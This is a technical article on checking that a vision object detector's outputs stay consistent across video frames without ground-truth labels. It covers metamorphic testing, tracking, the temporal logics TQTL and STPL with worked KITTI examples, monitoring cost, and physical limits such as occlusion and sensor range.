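# Temporal consistency of object detections as a requirement that can be checked without labels

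## What the requirement says and why it needs no labels

An object detector is a program, almost always a neural network, that takes a frame from a camera or another sensor and returns a list of the objects in it. Driver-assistance systems, traffic cameras, drones and mobile robots use detectors to find cars, people and obstacles. Temporal consistency is the requirement that the lists for successive frames fit together. A car in the road should still be there a fraction of a second later, close to where it was, and it should still be a car. A program can check this without knowing what the frames really contain, so the check can't confirm that the detections are correct.

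### Boxes, scores and tracks

*Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (2019) describes each entry in a detector's output as a location, a category label and a confidence score. The location is a rectangle around the object, the label comes from a fixed list of classes, and the score usually lies between 0 and 1. Detectors with quite different designs share this format, so Taherin, Cano and colleagues (2026), in *Albireo*, could wrap the same software around two convolutional networks and a transformer without altering any of them.

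Detectors also return many boxes with low scores, so engineers discard those below a confidence threshold. The right threshold depends on the detector. In *Failing to Learn*, Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2017) used 0.5 for two detectors and 0.98 for a third, which gave high scores to many cars that did not exist.

Suppose a roadside camera films one car over three frames, and the detector outputs only boxes that score at least 0.5. In frame 1 it returns a box 120 pixels wide and 80 high, with class "car" and score 0.82. In frame 3 it returns a box of the same size 30 pixels further right, with score 0.80. In frame 2 the score drops to 0.46, so the output contains no car. This kind of gap is usually called flicker, and it occurs in practice. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan et al., 2020) shows three consecutive frames with a car missing from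 the detector's output in the middle one.

A person sees one car here, but the detector outputs two boxes in separate lists and does not mark them as the same object. Linking them is a separate step called association, which commonly uses intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. IoU is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. The boxes from frames 1 and 3 share 7,200 pixels and together cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.6.

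A tracker is a program that makes these links throughout a video and gives each object an identity; the detections under one identity form a track. Bewley, Ge and colleagues (2016) describe a tracker called SORT in *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking*. It predicts each known object's next box by assuming that the object keeps its velocity. It then computes the IoU between each prediction and each new detection, chooses the set of pairs with the highest total IoU, and rejects any pair whose IoU is below a minimum. An unmatched detection starts a new track after a probationary period. A track ends after a set number of frames without a match (one in the paper), and an object that comes back later gets a new identity. Adžemović (2025) reports in a survey, *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking*, that detecting first and linking afterwards remains the dominant approach.

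### The oracle problem

Software testers normally run a program on an input and compare the result with the correct one. The test oracle is whatever determines if the result is correct. For frame 2, the oracle would have to be a person who looks at the image and draws a box around the car. People have done this for the datasets on which developers train and score detectors, but it is impractical for a fleet on the road. Ramanagopal and colleagues imagine hundreds of vehicles in one city, each with several cameras that capture tens of images per second.

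A written rule cannot replace the person either. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin et al., 2024) lists the lack of a well-defined specification among the basic difficulties of learned perception. The model learns from examples, and nobody has written down which arrangements of pixels count as a pedestrian. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) describes an older workaround, which is to run several systems built for the same job and treat disagreement between them as a sign of error. This method cannot detect errors that all the systems share, such as when every detector misses the same car.

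Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed testing programs whose output is hard to verify by running them on related inputs and comparing the results. One of their example programs finds the shortest path between two points in a network whose links run both ways. If the program reports a distance *p* from *x* to *y*, confirming that no shorter path exists is impractical in a large network. But the distance from *y* to *x* must also be *p*, and so must the sum of the distances from *x* to a point on the reported path and from that point to *y*. In their worked case, a faulty program returns 34, which would be hard to dispute by inspection in a large network, but the results for the reversed trip and the two part-trips expose the fault.

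A requirement of this kind is a metamorphic relation. *Evaluating Human Trajectory Prediction with Metamorphic Testing* (2024) gives the general form, for a program *P* and two inputs *x* and *y*:

r_in(*x*, *y*) ⇒ r_out(*P*(*x*), *P*(*y*))

When two inputs are related in a specified way, their outputs must also be related in a specified way, though not necessarily equal. Adigun, Eisele and Felderer (2022), in *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations*, give the example of a shop's search page, where adding a region filter must return a subset of the unfiltered results. Testers can confirm a violation without knowing the correct output for either input, as *Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems* (2025) stresses. Satisfying the relation is necessary but not sufficient for correctness, since two wrong outputs can also satisfy it.

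### Consecutive frames as related inputs

Testers of vision systems usually make the second input by editing the first. *MarMot* (Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues, 2023) darkens, blurs or mirrors a camera image, runs the driving network again on the edited image and compares the steering commands. A mirrored road should produce the opposite steering angle. *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* pastes an extra object into a picture and checks that the other detections stay the same. Both methods require running the network a second time. The edited image must also be realistic, because a network's response to an image that no camera would produce is little evidence of its reliability on the road.

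Video supplies related inputs without any editing. *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2022) argues that a consistency measure needs images that already look alike to the human eye. It recommends consecutive video frames over standard image collections, whose pictures differ too much. The detector processes both frames anyway, so the check adds only the work of linking and comparing two short lists of detections.

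Unlike a tester who edits an image, a tester who compares two frames doesn't know exactly what changed, only how much time passed between them. The tester expects the car to still be in view in the later frame but cannot confirm this without a label, so the relations below all have exceptions.

### Three continuity relations

Write *b*(*k*, *t*) for the box that track *k* has in frame *t*, and *c*(*k*, *t*) for its class.

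Persistence requires that *b*(*k*, *t*) exist whenever *b*(*k*, *t*−1) and *b*(*k*, *t*+1) exist, so an object detected before and after a frame should also be detected in that frame. To cover longer gaps, a developer picks a time window and flags every gap shorter than it. A simpler version requires only that an object in one frame also appear in the next, but it is violated each time something drives out of view. Adžemović's formal statement of the tracking problem lets the set of visible objects change with every frame because objects constantly enter, exit and return. Checking both sides of the gap removes most of these cases. It can still flag a car that is hidden when a van passes in front of it, or an object at the edge of the sensor's range, which may drop out and come back. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023) points out that whether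 a miss at the edge of the range counts as an error depends on whether the test concerns the perception software alone or the sensor as well.

Plausible motion requires IoU(*b*(*k*, *t*+1), *p*(*k*, *t*+1)) ≥ *m*, where *p* is the box predicted from the object's earlier movement and *m* is a chosen minimum. If positions are in metres, the relation can instead cap the distance between two detections at a maximum speed multiplied by the elapsed time. The example car moves 15 pixels per frame, so a box 300 pixels away in frame 2 would not overlap the prediction. An object that has just entered has no earlier movement to predict from. Exit and partial occlusion distort the box. For example, as a car moves behind a wall, the box around its visible part narrows and its centre shifts, although the car moves steadily.

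The stable-class relation requires that *c*(*k*, *t*) = *c*(*k*, *t*+1). It applies only where both detections exist, so entry and exit need no special treatment here. Occlusion can make an object harder to recognise but doesn't change its class, so a detector that labels a half-hidden lorry "car" is still wrong. Exceptions come from the list of classes, since a cyclist who gets off and walks may move from one class to another. The 2018 crash of an automated test car in Tempe, Arizona, also involved class switches on a single object.

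### What a violation proves

Each relation follows from three premises taken together: the detector's outputs are right, the association is right, and the assumption about the world holds (one object, visible throughout, moving within the limit). If the relation fails, at least one premise is false. The failure does not identify which. The gap in frame 2 fits at least four different streets:

| What happened in the street | Frame 1 (car) | Frame 2 (no car) | Frame 3 (car) | What failed |
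|---|---|---|---|---|
| One car, visible throughout | right | wrong | right | the detector, once |
| No car, only a reflection in a window | wrong | right | wrong | the detector, twice |
| One car leaves, another arrives | right | right | right | the association |
| A van hides the car for a moment | right | right | right | the assumption of visibility |

Most people would guess that the detector missed a car, and they would often be right. But if it detected a reflection in the other two frames, the frame without a detection is the correct one, and a majority vote over the three would make the output worse. Ramanagopal and colleagues treat each gap as a hypothesis about a missed object, and they name intermittent false detections and tracker failures as sources of false alarms. Ayerdi and colleagues note a similar ambiguity with edited images, where the output may be correct for the original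 and wrong only for the edited copy.

If an object's class does not change and its detections are matched correctly across frames, then labelling it "car" in one frame and "bus" in the next means that at least one label is wrong. The inconsistency does not show which one, and both are wrong if the object is a tram.

The absence of violations does not show that the detections are correct. An object that the detector never reports has no box and therefore no track, so none of the three relations applies to it. A lorry labelled "car" in every frame is misclassified, but its class is stable. A detector that returned an empty list for every frame would satisfy all three relations. Ramanagopal and colleagues state that their own method cannot find objects that the detector never detects. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) address the same problem in *TRIM*. Networks can silently miss objects while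 their outputs look plausible, so *TRIM* searches for signs of a miss in the network's internal activations instead of its boxes.

A count of violations is therefore not an error rate, and it can fall while the number of errors rises. In the example, the car scores 0.82, 0.46 and 0.80 in the three frames. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector misses the car once, in the second frame, and this flicker counts as a violation. Raising the threshold to 0.9 removes the violation, because the detector then misses the car in all three frames.

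### Recordings and live systems, detectors and trackers

Chen and colleagues meant their method for both testing before release and use in production. For continuity relations, these settings differ in which frames are available to the check. An offline program has the whole recording, so it can use frame 3 to judge frame 2, and it produces a list of suspicious places for people to inspect. A runtime monitor works while the vehicle drives, and its alarms may have to trigger a response such as braking. When the car disappears in frame 2, frame 3 is not available yet. The monitor can raise an alarm immediately, which will be false if the car has simply left, or it can wait, which at 10 frames per second delays the alarm by a tenth of a second per frame. Ramanagopal and colleagues describe a car that pulls out of a driveway and is detected only ten frames later, when a collision may already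 have happened.

The result also depends on whether the program checks raw detections or a tracker's output. Raw detections have no identities, so the program must associate them itself and can make mistakes in doing so. A tracker's output has identities, but the tracker has already used continuity to assign them. SORT does not link boxes that overlap too little, so an implausible jump never appears within a track, only as one track ending and another beginning. With the one-frame limit of Bewley and colleagues, the example car becomes two tracks with no gap in either, so a check that looks for gaps within tracks finds none.

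A tracker can hide a detector's brief misses. When the detector loses an object that it had recently detected with high confidence, the system of Taherin and colleagues outputs the predicted box instead, up to a fixed number of frames, so the final output stays continuous. Trackers can also introduce violations. If a car and a bus pass close together and the tracker swaps their identities, the car seems to turn into a bus even though every detection is correct. Adžemović counts such an identity switch as an association error, separate from missed and false detections. Tracker output alone is not enough to distinguish it from a detector's class switch.

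## The requirement written in temporal logic

The three continuity relations are simple enough to program directly, as a loop over tracks with a few comparisons. But this code gets hard to maintain once a developer has dozens of checks, each with its own time limit and exceptions. The developer can instead write each requirement as a formula in a temporal logic, which adds operators about time to "and", "or" and "not". One general program, the monitor, then checks whether a recording satisfies a given formula.

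### Why fixed signals are not enough

In linear temporal logic, □φ means φ holds now and in every later frame, ◇φ means φ holds now or in some later frame, and ○φ means φ holds in the next frame. Signal temporal logic (STL) applies such operators to numerical signals and adds time limits. For example, □[0,10] (speed < 30) requires a vehicle's speed to stay below 30 for the next ten seconds.

To write an STL formula, an engineer has to name its signals in advance. This works for a speedometer, but a detector's output has no fixed set of signals. If the engineer treated the example car's score as a signal, it would have no value before the car arrives or after it leaves, and the next car would need its own signal. *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Perception Systems for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fainekos, Amor and colleagues, 2020) identifies this changing number of objects as an important difference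 from STL monitoring. The document is a patent application for Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL), which Adel Dokhanchi and others developed in 2018.

TQTL adds quantifiers over the objects in a frame. The expression ∀id@x means "for every object in the current frame", and ∃id@x means "for at least one object in the current frame". The monitor looks up the list of objects in each frame, so the same formula works for any number of objects.

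The "@x" stores the current frame's number in the variable x, so that a later part of the formula can refer to that frame, for instance to compare an object's class in that frame with its class in a later one. This operation, called freezing, comes from an older logic, timed propositional temporal logic (TPTL), which *An Efficient Algorithm for Monitoring Practical TPTL Specifications* (2016) describes as linear temporal logic extended with time variables and a freeze quantifier.

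### A cyclist in TQTL

Fainekos and colleagues use the case of a car following a cyclist. The car needs the right class to predict how the person ahead will move. Writing C for class and P for confidence score, they require:

□ x.∀id₁@x, ( (C(x, id₁) = cyclist ∧ P(x, id₁) > 0.7) → □ y.( (x ≤ y ∧ y ≤ x + 5) → C(y, id₁) = cyclist ∧ P(y, id₁) > 0.6 ) )

In words, whenever the detector reports a cyclist with a score above 0.7, it must still report that object as a cyclist, with a score above 0.6, in each of the next five frames. The CPS-VO project poster *Spatio Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems* states that checking this kind of requirement needs no ground truth.

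Fainekos and colleagues ran SqueezeDet, a small convolutional detector, on a recording from KITTI, a set of driving videos from Karlsruhe, and matched the objects between frames by hand. The output violated the formula because it contained no cyclist in frames 84 and 85, where the detector had reported a pedestrian at the cyclist's position.

Arizona State University's granted patent, *Systems and methods for evaluating perception systems for autonomous vehicles*, then relaxes the formula to also accept a pedestrian with a score above 0.6 whose box centre lies less than 40 pixels from the cyclist's earlier one. The same output satisfies this version. The relaxation makes sense if the car's motion prediction can tolerate a brief change of class. But the detector's mistake is the same under both formulas, so whether the output should pass depends on what the rest of the vehicle can tolerate.

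*Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems* presents TQTL as an alternative to testing against ground-truth labels. But this check doesn't catch an error that is consistent across frames. If SqueezeDet had classified the cyclist as a pedestrian from the first frame, its output would have satisfied the formula.

The "quality" in TQTL's name refers to a number that the monitor computes alongside the verdict. A comparison such as P > 0.5 has the value P − 0.5, "or" takes the larger of two values, and "always" takes the smallest value over all frames. A positive result means the output satisfies the formula. If the requirement is that every frame contain a car with a score above 0.5, the example car's scores of 0.82, 0.46 and 0.80 give the frames values of 0.32, −0.04 and 0.30. The result is −0.04, a narrow failure. If the engineers discard low-scoring boxes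 before the monitor receives them, frame 2 contains no car and the result is minus infinity. The monitor therefore needs the boxes below the confidence threshold to distinguish a narrow failure from a complete loss of the detection.

### Regions in Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic

TQTL treats a box as a set of coordinates that a custom function can read. It has no operators for regions, so it cannot express that two boxes overlap. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) adds these operators in Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL). One of the paper's motivating examples is the requirement that objects do not "teleport" from frame to frame. TQTL can partly express this requirement, since the relaxed cyclist formula limits the distance between two box centres. STPL can also require the boxes to overlap.

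In STPL, σ(id) is the region inside an object's box, and ⊓ is the intersection of two regions. The operator □ˢ intersects a region across a run of frames, leaving only the points that the region covers in every frame. A boxed ∃ tests whether a region is nonempty. Formulas can also use areas, distances, and the time since the frozen frame x, in seconds (τ − x) or frames (F − x).

STPL also has operators for the past. The operator ⊙ refers to the previous frame. It is weak, meaning that it counts as satisfied in the first frame, which has no previous frame. Without this convention, every recording would start with failures unrelated to the detector.

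### Four requirements as formulas

Hekmatnejad and colleagues formalise a long list of requirements. Four of them correspond closely to persistence, stable class, plausible motion and steady confidence.

Requirement 5 is about new objects:

□ ∀id₁@x. ( (⊙ ∀id₃. id₁ ≠ id₃) ⇒ □ ( (τ − x ≤ 1 ∧ F − x ≤ 2) ⇒ ∃id₂. id₁ = id₂ ) )

If an object was absent from the previous frame, it must be present in the next two frames, provided that they fall within one second. This catches detections that appear for a frame or two and vanish, such as a reflection. It does not catch a later gap in an object's track, because by then the object is no longer new. STPL can express the gap relation as well:

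□ ∀id₁. ( (○○ ∃id₃. id₃ = id₁) ⇒ (○ ∃id₂. id₂ = id₁) )

Any object that is present now and two frames from now must also be present in between.

Requirement 6 is that a new object receives a class within one second and then keeps it until it disappears. The part about keeping the class reads:

□ ∀id₁@x. ( C(id₁) > 0 ⇒ □ ∀id₃. ( (F − x ≥ 1 ∧ id₃ = id₁) ⇒ C(id₁) = C(id₃) ) )

A class of 0 means "not yet classified". Because of the freeze, C(id₁) is the object's class in frame x, while C(id₃) is its class in the later frame. The quantifier ∀id₃ covers only objects that exist in that later frame, so an object that leaves doesn't violate the formula. The other part, for objects that start without a class, is stricter than its wording suggests. It contains □ ∃id₂, which requires the object to exist in every later frame of the recording, so an object that gets its class on time and then drives away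 violates it.

Requirement 7 asks for boxes that overlap themselves over time. The first version, nonempty(□ˢ p), requires a region p to keep at least one point in common over the whole recording. Hekmatnejad and colleagues call this too strict and limit it to the next three frames:

□ ∀id₁. nonempty( □ˢ[0,3] σ(id₁) )

This works as a motion check only if the camera takes frames fast enough for a moving object's boxes to overlap.

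Requirement 12 covers pedestrians whom the detector reports with high confidence:

□ ∀id₁@x. ( (C(id₁) = Ped ∧ P(id₁) > 0.8) ⇒ □ ( τ − x ≤ 1 ⇒ ∃id₂. ( id₁ = id₂ ∧ P(id₂) > 0.7 ∧ C(id₂) = Ped ∧ ∀id₃. (id₂ ≠ id₃ ⇒ ¬nonempty(σ(id₂) ⊓ σ(id₃))) ) ) )

If the detector reports a pedestrian with a score above 0.8, then for the next second it must keep reporting a pedestrian with the same identity and a score above 0.7, and no other box may overlap the pedestrian's. The formula has no exception for someone who walks out of view within that second. Two people walking side by side would also violate it if their boxes overlapped, even though the detector made no mistake. On a crowded pavement, most alarms would probably be false.

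### Six frames worked by hand

Hekmatnejad and colleagues test their formulas on six KITTI frames, 0.04 seconds apart, with boxes from SqueezeDet. They assign the identities by hand and note that some objects are not tracked correctly. The paper prints the box coordinates, so the boxes can also be sorted by position in the image instead of by identity. Each cell below gives a box's identity, class and score.

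| Position in the image | Frame 0 | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 | Frame 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 car 0.88 | 1 car 0.88 | 1 car 0.89 | 1 car 0.92 | 1 car 0.91 | 1 car 0.92 |
| Centre, wide box | 2 cyclist 0.75 | 2 cyclist 0.57 | 2 pedestrian 0.65 | 2 cyclist 0.59 | none | 2 cyclist 0.62 |
| Centre, narrow box | 3 pedestrian 0.63 | none | none | 3 pedestrian 0.72 | 2 pedestrian 0.80 | 3 pedestrian 0.68 |
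| Right | 4 pedestrian 0.64 | 3 pedestrian 0.64 | 3 pedestrian 0.64 | 5 pedestrian 0.76; 4 car 0.58 | none | none |

Identity 2 changes from cyclist to pedestrian between frames 1 and 2. Its two boxes have an IoU of 0.76, so they almost certainly surround the same person, and this is a real class switch. The class changes back in frame 3, where the IoU with the previous box is 0.79. Hekmatnejad and colleagues correctly report that identity 2 causes the recording to violate requirement 6.

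Identity 2 changes class again between frames 3 and 4, but this time the box also shrinks to half its width. The new box has an IoU of 0.43 with the previous box of identity 2 and 0.82 with the previous box of identity 3. The detector lost the wide box and kept the narrow one, and identity 2 was assigned to the wrong box. In frame 5, identity 2 returns to the wide box. A program that counts class changes per identity would find four for identity 2, two of which are identity errors.

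On the right of the image, identity 3 seems to jump about 350 pixels between frames 0 and 1. No pedestrian moves that far in 0.04 seconds. The box of identity 4 in frame 0 has an IoU of 0.68 with the box of identity 3 in frame 1, so both boxes show the same pedestrian, whose identity changed from 4 to 3.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues report a violation of requirement 5, but because of this mix-up, the formula flags the wrong object at frame 0. Identity 4 is new in frame 0 and absent from frames 1 and 2, so it violates the formula, although the pedestrian never left. The narrow box in the centre did vanish in frames 1 and 2, but its identity, 3, is still in use for the pedestrian on the right, so it satisfies the formula.

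The same thing happens with the gap relation. Identity 3 is present in frames 3 and 5 but missing in frame 4. This counts as a gap, even though the narrow box is in frame 4 under identity 2. The wide box is missing in frame 4, but the formula does not flag it.

Even the real disappearance of the narrow box may not be an error. In frame 0 the box lies entirely inside the cyclist's box, so the detector may have reported one person twice, as a cyclist and as a pedestrian. If so, the detections in frame 1 are more accurate than those in frame 0.

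Identities 4 and 5 first appear in frame 3, are gone in frames 4 and 5, and also violate requirement 5. The pedestrian's violation is probably a real detection error. The left edge of the pedestrian's box had been moving 16 to 34 pixels per frame and was at pixel 938, in an image that Hekmatnejad and colleagues take to be 1,100 pixels wide. At that rate, the pedestrian needed roughly 5 to 10 more frames to leave the picture. The car box at nearly the same place is harder to judge. Its IoU with the pedestrian's box in frame 2 is 0.65, slightly above the 0.63 for the pedestrian box in frame 3, so a tracker that linked boxes by IoU alone could choose the car and create a class switch.

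The parked-looking car on the left easily satisfies requirement 7, because its boxes in frames 0 to 3 share a region 155 pixels wide and 114 high. Identity 3's boxes in frames 0 and 1 do not overlap, so the recording violates the formula, again because of an identity error. A related requirement is at least 10 percent overlap over three frames "for all detected cars". Hekmatnejad and colleagues report that the six frames satisfy it. This is true of the cars, but the printed formula quantifies over every object, and identity 3 violates it.

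The recording satisfies requirement 12 only because no pedestrian scores above 0.8. The one in frame 4 scores exactly 0.80. If the formula said "at least 0.8", the recording would violate it one frame later, because identity 2 is a cyclist in frame 5. Correcting the identities would not remove the violation, because the narrow box then scores 0.68 and overlaps the cyclist's box. A requirement that is satisfied only because its condition never applied gives no evidence about the detector, and the result "satisfied" alone does not show whether the condition applied.

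Another of their requirements is that an object's confidence score may not fall by more than a tenth of its value within two seconds, unless the frame rate drops below 10 frames per second during the first second. The cyclist's score violates this requirement because it falls by 24 percent, from 0.75 to 0.57, between frames 0 and 1.

### The assumption of unique identities

Hekmatnejad and colleagues explicitly assume that a tracker gives each object one identity and keeps it for all frames. They write that relaxing this assumption would require reasoning with probabilities, which they leave out of scope. Most of their formulas also assume that the detector always detects objects. A developer who tests persistence is looking for cases where this second assumption is false, so it is best read as a way to keep the formulas short.

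Identity errors can hide violations as well as cause them. One requirement is that for the next second, an object that leaves on the right of the image may come back only from the right. The six frames satisfy this requirement, but Hekmatnejad and colleagues explain that the mixed-up identities kept the formula's precondition from holding where it should have.

They also offer a workaround for recordings without reliable identities. The formula tests whether two detections' boxes overlap and their classes agree, instead of whether their identities match. This would correctly link the pedestrian on the right in frames 0 and 1. The workaround needs a high enough frame rate and takes longer to compute, because the monitor has to store the earlier frame to retrieve the box. It also cannot support the stable-class relation, because if two detections must share a class to count as the same object,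 no object can ever change class. A developer who wants to find class switches without identities has to link boxes by position alone and accept mistakes like the one between the pedestrian and the car in frame 3.

### Inconsistent labels in KITTI

The monitor works on any list of boxes, including those that people drew. Hekmatnejad and colleagues therefore used it to check the labels of the KITTI tracking benchmark, on which developers train and score trackers. Under their requirement 15, an object that has a high score and is far from the image borders may vanish in the next frame only if another object occludes it. Occlusion here means that a second box overlaps the vanishing object's box, either in the same frame or between that frame and the next.

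Hekmatnejad and colleagues applied the formula to labels that mark a car as "largely occluded" and found inconsistencies in 17 of the 21 sequences. In sequence 0008, which has 390 images, the monitor flagged frames 11, 15 and 261 in under two seconds. In each case, a car is labeled "partly occluded" in one frame and "largely occluded" in the next. They call these labels wrong because the labels are inconsistent with the other occlusion labels.

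A car that slowly disappears behind another must change from "partly" to "largely" occluded in some frame, so the change does not by itself suggest a labeling mistake. Three published examples also do not establish how many of the flagged labels across the 17 sequences are mistakes. Still, the result matters for anyone who uses KITTI labels as ground truth for occlusion, because when a detector's output and a label disagree about a half-hidden car, the label may be wrong.

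Two further examples use nuScenes, a driving dataset with laser-scanner (lidar) data. Requirement 17 applies persistence backwards: a car driving toward the sensor vehicle must already have existed in the previous frame. The example violates this requirement. A car ahead is visible in the camera image, but the lidar returned no points from it, so it has no box until the next frame. The gap relation would miss this error because the car has no earlier detection. The formula covers only cars in the drivable area ahead, where a car is unlikely to appear suddenly.

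Requirement 18 covers the reverse case, in which a car's box must contain at least some lidar points unless something occludes the car. In the example, the data still include a box for a car that neither the cameras nor the lidar can detect at that moment. Hekmatnejad and colleagues note that this may be desired behaviour in a system that tracks objects. Checking continuity alone cannot show whether an empty box is a sensible prediction or is left over from an earlier detection.

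### What monitoring costs

Checking arbitrary STPL formulas is PSPACE-hard, so no known method does it in time polynomial in the size of the input. STPL inherits this hardness from TPTL. When a formula freezes one frame inside the scope of another and uses both, the monitor has to check combinations of frames.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues therefore concentrate on a fragment in which no time or object variable appears inside the scope of a later freeze. In this fragment the following formula is allowed:

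x₁. □ ( F − x₁ > 2 ∧ x₂. ◇ (τ − x₂ < 0.01) )

This one is not, because it uses x₁ after freezing x₂:

x₁. □ x₂. ◇ ( F − x₁ > 2 ∧ τ − x₂ < 0.01 )

In the allowed formula, the inner part does not depend on x₁, so the monitor can evaluate it once per frame, store the results in a table and reuse them for the outer part. Requirements 5, 6, 7 and 12 freeze at most one frame each, so they fall within the fragment.

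For formulas in the fragment that do not compute with regions, the running time is at most proportional to

S^k × V × L × n²

where S is the largest number of objects in a frame, k the number of nested object variables, V the number of frozen time variables, L the length of the formula and n the number of frames. Regions add a factor for the image resolution and one for the number of frames in the time window. They also need a suitable data structure. If the monitor stores a region as a plain list of rectangles, repeated unions and intersections can make the list grow exponentially, whereas a quadtree, which divides the image into ever smaller squares, keeps the growth polynomial.

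The bound is polynomial only while k stays fixed. Hekmatnejad and colleagues timed the check of requirement 15, which has three nested object variables, on 25 frames of artificial data. It took 0.06 seconds with at most 5 objects per frame and 20 seconds with at most 40. Doubling the number of objects should multiply the time by 2³ = 8, and the measured factors lie between about 5.5 and 8.3.

Two formulas that express the same requirement can take very different amounts of time to check. Hekmatnejad and colleagues write the requirement that every object keep exactly the same box in two ways. One formula compares each box with all later ones and took 63.5 seconds to check on 200 frames of the Berkeley DeepDrive dataset. The other tests whether the intersection of an object's boxes over time equals their union, and took 0.18 seconds. At 25 frames per second, 200 frames are eight seconds of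 video, so the slow version is usable only on recordings. A related tool, PerceMon, works while a system runs and checks formulas that refer only to the past.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues admit that STPL formulas are "rather complex even for experts", and the extra demand in requirement 6 and the missing restriction to cars support this. They developed PyFoReL, a Python-like language in which developers can build requirements from smaller parts.

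### Patterns and scores as alternatives

*Querying Perception Streams with Spatial Regular Expressions* (Anderson, Fainekos and colleagues, 2024) adapts regular expressions to video. Programmers use regular expressions to search text for patterns, such as a letter followed by any number of digits. A spatial regular expression describes a pattern of video frames instead of characters. Each element is a condition on one frame, such as "contains a car" or "contains a bus whose box overlaps a pedestrian's". The user joins these conditions with the standard operators for "followed by", "or" and "any number of times". The program returns every stretch of video that matches the pattern, whereas an STPL monitor returns a verdict on the whole recording.

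The advantage is speed, because Anderson and colleagues can reduce the problem to ordinary text matching and reuse existing software. Their tool, Strem, found over 20,000 matches within 296 milliseconds. They also connected it to a driving simulator to search a live stream.

Spatial regular expressions are limited for checking continuity because each condition covers a single frame. A variable can refer to a particular car within one frame, but not to the same car in the next. Anderson and colleagues' example, "a car appears in at least three consecutive frames", therefore matches even if each frame contains a different car. The pattern "a car, then no car, then a car" would find the example car's flicker on an otherwise empty road, but not on a busy road, where another car would be present in the middle frame. Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest using spatial regular expressions to quickly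 pick out promising stretches of a large dataset, then checking those stretches in detail with STPL formulas.

STPL still gives only a true or false verdict, even when the detector's scores were close to the limit. *Confidence Scores for Temporal Properties over Sequences of Predictions* addresses this for detectors such as YOLO by using the confidence scores for individual frames to derive a score for a statement about the whole sequence, such as "a car is detected at all times in the video". Developers could use these scores to rank sequences, for example to choose which ones people should inspect first. Like TQTL's quality value, the derived score still depends on the detector's own scores.

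## How far physics justifies the continuity assumptions

A car cannot cease to exist between two frames or cross a junction in a tenth of a second. But the continuity relations apply to bounding boxes, which also depend on what reaches the sensor and how the detector responds, and physics limits both of these factors much less.

The confidence threshold alone can make detections of a parked car appear and disappear. Suppose the car's score has a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and varies normally and independently between frames. The score then falls below a threshold of 0.5 in 16% of frames. At 10 frames per second, the detector misses the car once or twice a second, although nothing in the street has changed. No physical law prevents these gaps. We can only infer from physics that each one is an error, because the car was there and in plain view.

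### Hidden objects

Object permanence is the understanding that things continue to exist when they are out of sight. *Learning Object Permanence from Video* (Shamsian, Kleinfeld et al., 2020) distinguishes objects that are visible, occluded by another object, contained in another object, or carried along inside one. A pedestrian who walks behind a van is occluded, while one who gets into a taxi is contained, and then carried when the taxi drives off. A detector is right to report no pedestrian in all of these cases except the visible one.

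Very short gaps in detection are good evidence of an error because full occlusion takes time. If two objects are at a similar distance from the camera, an object of length L completely hides one of width w while they move a distance of L − w relative to each other. A pedestrian 0.5 m wide who walks at 1.5 m/s behind a parked van 5 m long disappears for 3 seconds. If the pedestrian stands still and the van drives past at 50 km/h, the gap lasts 0.32 seconds, or about three frames at 10 Hz. A one-frame gap requires a thinner or faster occluder, such as a roadside pole close to a moving camera.

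Hekmatnejad and colleagues account for occlusion in their requirement 15, which allows an object to disappear if another box overlaps its own. But overlap in a flat image does not show which object is in front. A pedestrian standing in front of a parked car overlaps the car's box, so a detector could lose the pedestrian without violating the requirement. Walls, hedges and bus shelters also hide people, but most detectors have no class for them, so there is no overlapping box and the requirement produces a false alarm. If distances are known, the requirement could at least specify that the occluder must be nearer than the object it hides.

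A stricter check would also predict where the hidden object should reappear. *Object Permanence Filter for Robust Tracking with Interactive Robots* (2024) describes a tracker that detects an occlusion, infers from the neighbouring objects which one is in the way, estimates the hidden object's movement from its last few positions, and updates the uncertainty of that estimate. In *Learning Object Permanence from Videos via Latent Imaginations* (2023), a neural network learns from video to follow hidden objects. Of the object representations the network formed before an occlusion, 96.6% had a tracking error below 10% when the objects left the scene.

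Street traffic is harder to predict, because a pedestrian behind a van can stop, turn back or get in. Since a program cannot always locate a hidden object, *Tracking through Containers and Occluders in the Wild* (2023) marks the occluder or container instead. A continuity check could likewise record that the pedestrian is somewhere behind the van, and allow them to reappear at either end.

### Limits of the sensor

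An object near the edge of the image can leave and re-enter several times as the vehicle turns or bounces, so Requirement 15 exempts a strip along each border, whose width the developer chooses. In the six KITTI frames, Hekmatnejad and colleagues count every object as close to a border, so the recording satisfies the requirement even though no object is tested. The strip along the bottom is the most worrying, because the boxes of people close to the camera often extend to the bottom of the image.

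Lidar also loses objects gradually with distance. Its laser beams spread apart, so the number that hit an object falls with the square of the distance. If the beams are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees apart vertically, about 87 of them hit a pedestrian 0.5 m wide and 1.7 m tall at 20 m, but only about 5 do at 80 m. With 5 points, a slight turn of the body can change whether the detector reports the pedestrian. A developer can limit the check to a maximum distance or a minimum number of points, but the minimum number would also exempt the nearby car in nuScenes that returned no points for one frame.

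Some sensors stop registering objects that are still in full view. An event camera records changes in brightness instead of full images, so a stationary object in front of a stationary camera produces almost no data. Wu, Gehrig and colleagues (2023) note in *LEOD* that a car can stop for more than ten seconds in real traffic and trigger no events. A detector for such a camera needs a memory of earlier data, and a persistence check would mostly test that memory.

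### Sudden appearances close ahead

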